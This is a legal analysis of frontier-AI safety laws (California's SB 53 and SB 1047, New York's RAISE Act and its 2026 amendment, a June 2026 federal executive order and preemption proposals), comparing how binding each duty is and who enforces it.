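The duty to comply matters most for enforcement. Under California Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. In the EU, by contrast, breaking a promise made under the code of practice is not in itself an infringement.

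The official digest printed at the head of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* says that a developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and omits the statute's words "comply with". The digest is not part of the law, so the omission has no legal effect, but a company that relied on the digest would underestimate its duties.

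#### What the framework has to contain

The statute lists ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigates the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each one. That word sets no minimum, so a developer could meet this requirement for outside evaluation by stating that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

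The same applies to technical standards. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company could write that it has read them all and adopted none. The attorney general might argue that "incorporating" presupposes adopting at least some, but the provision requires only a description. If the company writes that it follows a particular international standard, the duty to "comply with" its framework makes that standard binding. The company can therefore be fined for ignoring a standard only if its framework says it follows that standard.

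Whether a company has broken SB 53 can depend on how it worded its own framework, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework prescribed for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Companies have a reason to prefer loose wording because they, rather than the legislature, write the framework. A court could read ambiguities against the company, as courts often do with contracts, but no court has yet ruled on the point.

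Developers can also change the commitments in their frameworks, but the statute requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this lets a company drop an inconvenient test, release the model the next day and announce the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published framework binds the company until the new version appears. That reading seems better, because otherwise publishing the framework would protect nobody.

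#### Statements that mislead

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their framework.

The prohibition does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The word "and" makes this exception fairly narrow. Suppose a company announces that its filter blocks all requests about nerve agents. The executive who approved the announcement believed it, but the company's engineers had reported failures a week earlier. The executive acted in good faith, but the company would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. If the exception said "or" instead of "and", good faith alone would be a defence.

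This duty partly makes up for a company's freedom to set lenient terms, because it bars a company with a weak plan from describing that plan as strong.

#### Who is covered

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that President Biden's rescinded executive order on AI used the same figure. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Smaller frontier developers need no framework, but they must publish a report before releasing a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements.

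The revenue test exempts not only small companies but also a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. SB 1047 would have covered such a laboratory because the bill used a test based on training cost.

SB 53 also covers a company that keeps a powerful model for its own research, while under the AI Act such a company can argue that it has no obligations under Article 55. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. The definition does not mention placing the model on the market, and the developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use.

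The executive can recommend changes to these definitions, but only the legislature can make them. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology "shall make recommendations" every year from January 2027 on whether to update the definitions. An outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature acts.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The bill resembled SB 1047. It required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol, implement appropriate safeguards and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also prohibited them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least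 $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise. By New York custom, the governor in such cases signs the original bill and the legislature promptly passes another to amend it. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment, S8828, on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

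New York's amended Act no longer bans deployment that creates an unreasonable risk. It requires companies to publish and follow a framework like the one California requires. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas earlier versions used training costs, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California normally allows 15 days. The state also created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

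Because New York's custom is to sign bills first and amend them later, the original bill's ban on deployment seems, on paper, to have been law for about a week. The bill was to take effect 90 days after signature, on 19 March 2026, and the governor signed the amendment eight days after that date. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The table compares the bills under the six questions that decide whether a duty binds.

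| | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in revenue |
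| Main verbs | Shall take reasonable care; shall not release | Shall write, implement, comply with, publish | Shall implement; shall not deploy | Shall write, implement, comply with, publish |
| Required action | Prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Follow a safety plan of the company's own making | Use appropriate safeguards and avoid unreasonable risk | Follow a safety plan of the company's own making |
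| Start | Never (vetoed); penalties planned from January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent risk | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### A weak plan, faithfully followed

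Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. Its published safety plan requires one short test on biological weapons, after which the company may release the model unless the chief executive objects. The company follows the plan exactly. Months later, the model helps a group make a toxin, and 120 people die.

Under SB 1047's June 2024 text, the company would have been in breach before it finished the model, because no one could say that such a plan gave reasonable assurance. From 2026, the attorney general could have sought up to $20 million without proving that the plan's weakness led to the deaths.

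The August text would have made the case harder, but probably not by much. The attorney general would have had to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. Comparing the plan with other developers' plans would have helped considerably to prove the first point. The company could have stressed that it followed its plan, but that was only one of the considerations, and a court would have given it little weight because the plan required so little.

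The result is different under SB 53. The company wrote, published, implemented and complied with a framework, so it has broken none of these duties if the framework covers all ten topics. It must still report the deaths as a critical safety incident, and the attorney general would look for statements that made the test sound more rigorous than it was. If the company reports on time and has not exaggerated, it owes no penalty under the statute.

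New York's June 2025 bill would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for deploying the model. The attorney general would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable when the company released it. A later disaster would not be enough to prove this, but the single short test would be good evidence. The company would avoid a penalty in California, and would also avoid one under New York's amended Act if it reported the incident within 72 hours.

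The victims' families could sue for negligence whichever of these texts applied, and the weak plan would be important evidence. SB 1047 would have helped them further, because California's evidence code presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A company that complied with SB 53 has broken no statute, so the families would have to prove carelessness without that presumption.

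The comparison reverses if a careful company promises ten tests, runs nine, and releases a model that harms nobody. SB 53 exposes it to a penalty of up to $1 million. Under SB 1047's final text, it would have faced no penalty unless the missing test created an imminent risk. SB 53 is easier to enforce before a disaster because the attorney general only has to compare a document with what the company did. But a company that promised only one short test and ran it would face no penalty, even though it tested less. Publicity is supposed to correct this by letting customers, insurers and employees see which plans are weak. It is doubtful that they will act on this information, and even if they did, a company with a weak plan would only lose business, without facing a state lawsuit.

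### How American courts read "shall" and findings

All these texts impose their duties with "shall", which American courts normally read as mandatory. The leading modern case is *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016). A federal statute provided that the Department of Veterans Affairs "shall award" certain contracts through competitions limited to veteran-owned businesses. The department argued that it could ignore the rule once it had met its annual targets for such contracts, because the sentence began by referring to those targets. The Supreme Court unanimously held that "shall", unlike "may", usually connotes a requirement, and that the opening reference to targets was a statement of purpose that did not make the requirement optional.

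There is little doubt that "shall" in SB 53 is mandatory, because the law is part of California's Business and Professions Code, and section 19 of that code defines "shall" as mandatory and "may" as permissive. However, no one is obliged to enforce the company's duties. The penalty clause allows a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General", so members of the public cannot claim the penalty if the Attorney General decides not to sue.

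American statutes often begin with findings, which resemble the recitals of an EU law. Legislators vote on findings as part of the act, but findings rarely create duties. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of an institution in Pennsylvania relied on a federal act in which Congress had found that people with developmental disabilities "have a right to appropriate treatment". The Supreme Court held that a general statement of findings was "too thin a reed" to support enforceable rights. The result is similar to *Nilsson*, where the European Court gave no binding force to a recital containing "must". *Pennhurst* is slightly narrower, because the Court also relied on a rule that Congress must clearly state any conditions it attaches to money for the states.

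A finding in SB 53 invites the same argument. The legislature observes there that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is close to the standard in SB 1047, but no operative section of SB 53 repeats it. The attorney general could cite the finding to support a strict reading of the framework duty, but it would not support a penalty against the company in the toxin example, even though that company's fault was a lack of due care.

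### The federal order of June 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which AI developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes these events, concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

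The order could not have forced the withdrawal. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. An order that describes its framework as voluntary imposes no duty to take part, so a company that declines breaks no law.

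The binding force came from export-control law, whose main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress wrote it with goods such as machine tools, chips and weapons components in mind, but it also covers software and technology. It answers all six questions about a binding duty:

1. It applies to any person who exports a controlled item or transfers one abroad.
2. It makes violations "unlawful".
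3. The required action is to obtain a licence or refrain from the export.
4. The duty starts when the Commerce Department imposes the control, and the department can do this by notifying a single company, without a public rule.
5. Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.
6. The Commerce Department and federal prosecutors enforce it.

This statute does not address whether a model is safe for Americans to use. But a company that offers a model online worldwide and employs foreign engineers may find it hard to keep the model from foreigners without withdrawing it for everyone. The government's legal position was open to dispute, because older Commerce Department guidance generally treated access to software over the internet as a service, not an export. But a company that challenged the government would have faced weeks or months without its best products,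 and the 2018 Act excludes the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency's decision in court.

The disclaimer of licensing was therefore accurate but of little use to Anthropic, because it limited only what the order itself required. It did not restrict the Commerce Department's existing powers under another law. A clause forbidding agencies to use export controls against companies that stayed outside the framework would have given more protection, at least until the president changed the order.

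Combining a voluntary framework with an unrelated binding power also makes the system hard to assess. A licensing statute would have to specify what an applicant must show, how long the government may take and where to appeal, but a voluntary framework can omit all of this. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding details of the framework in early November.

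California's SB 53 could, unusually, make voluntary federal guidance binding. The law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal guidance on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer may then declare that it will follow that guidance instead. After that, failing to meet the guidance violates SB 53, even if the federal government regards the guidance as optional.

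### Can Washington set the state laws aside?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which is called preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit those laws by executive order instead, directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court and other agencies to put financial pressure on the states.

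That order did not repeal SB 53 or any other state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then. It maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November. This is right about a president acting alone, but an agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The administration's difficulty is finding an existing statute that gives an agency such power over AI safety.

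On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The 269-page draft, named the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

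If a federal bill preempted state laws on AI "development", SB 53 and RAISE would be the most obvious laws to fall, because they regulate companies for training frontier models. A state law on how employers use hiring software could survive because it regulates use. The bill's audits would partly replace the lost state requirements. They could be stricter than a plan the company writes itself, but only if the federal text gave auditors a standard to apply.

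Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law by late October 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Until Congress passes one, California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027.
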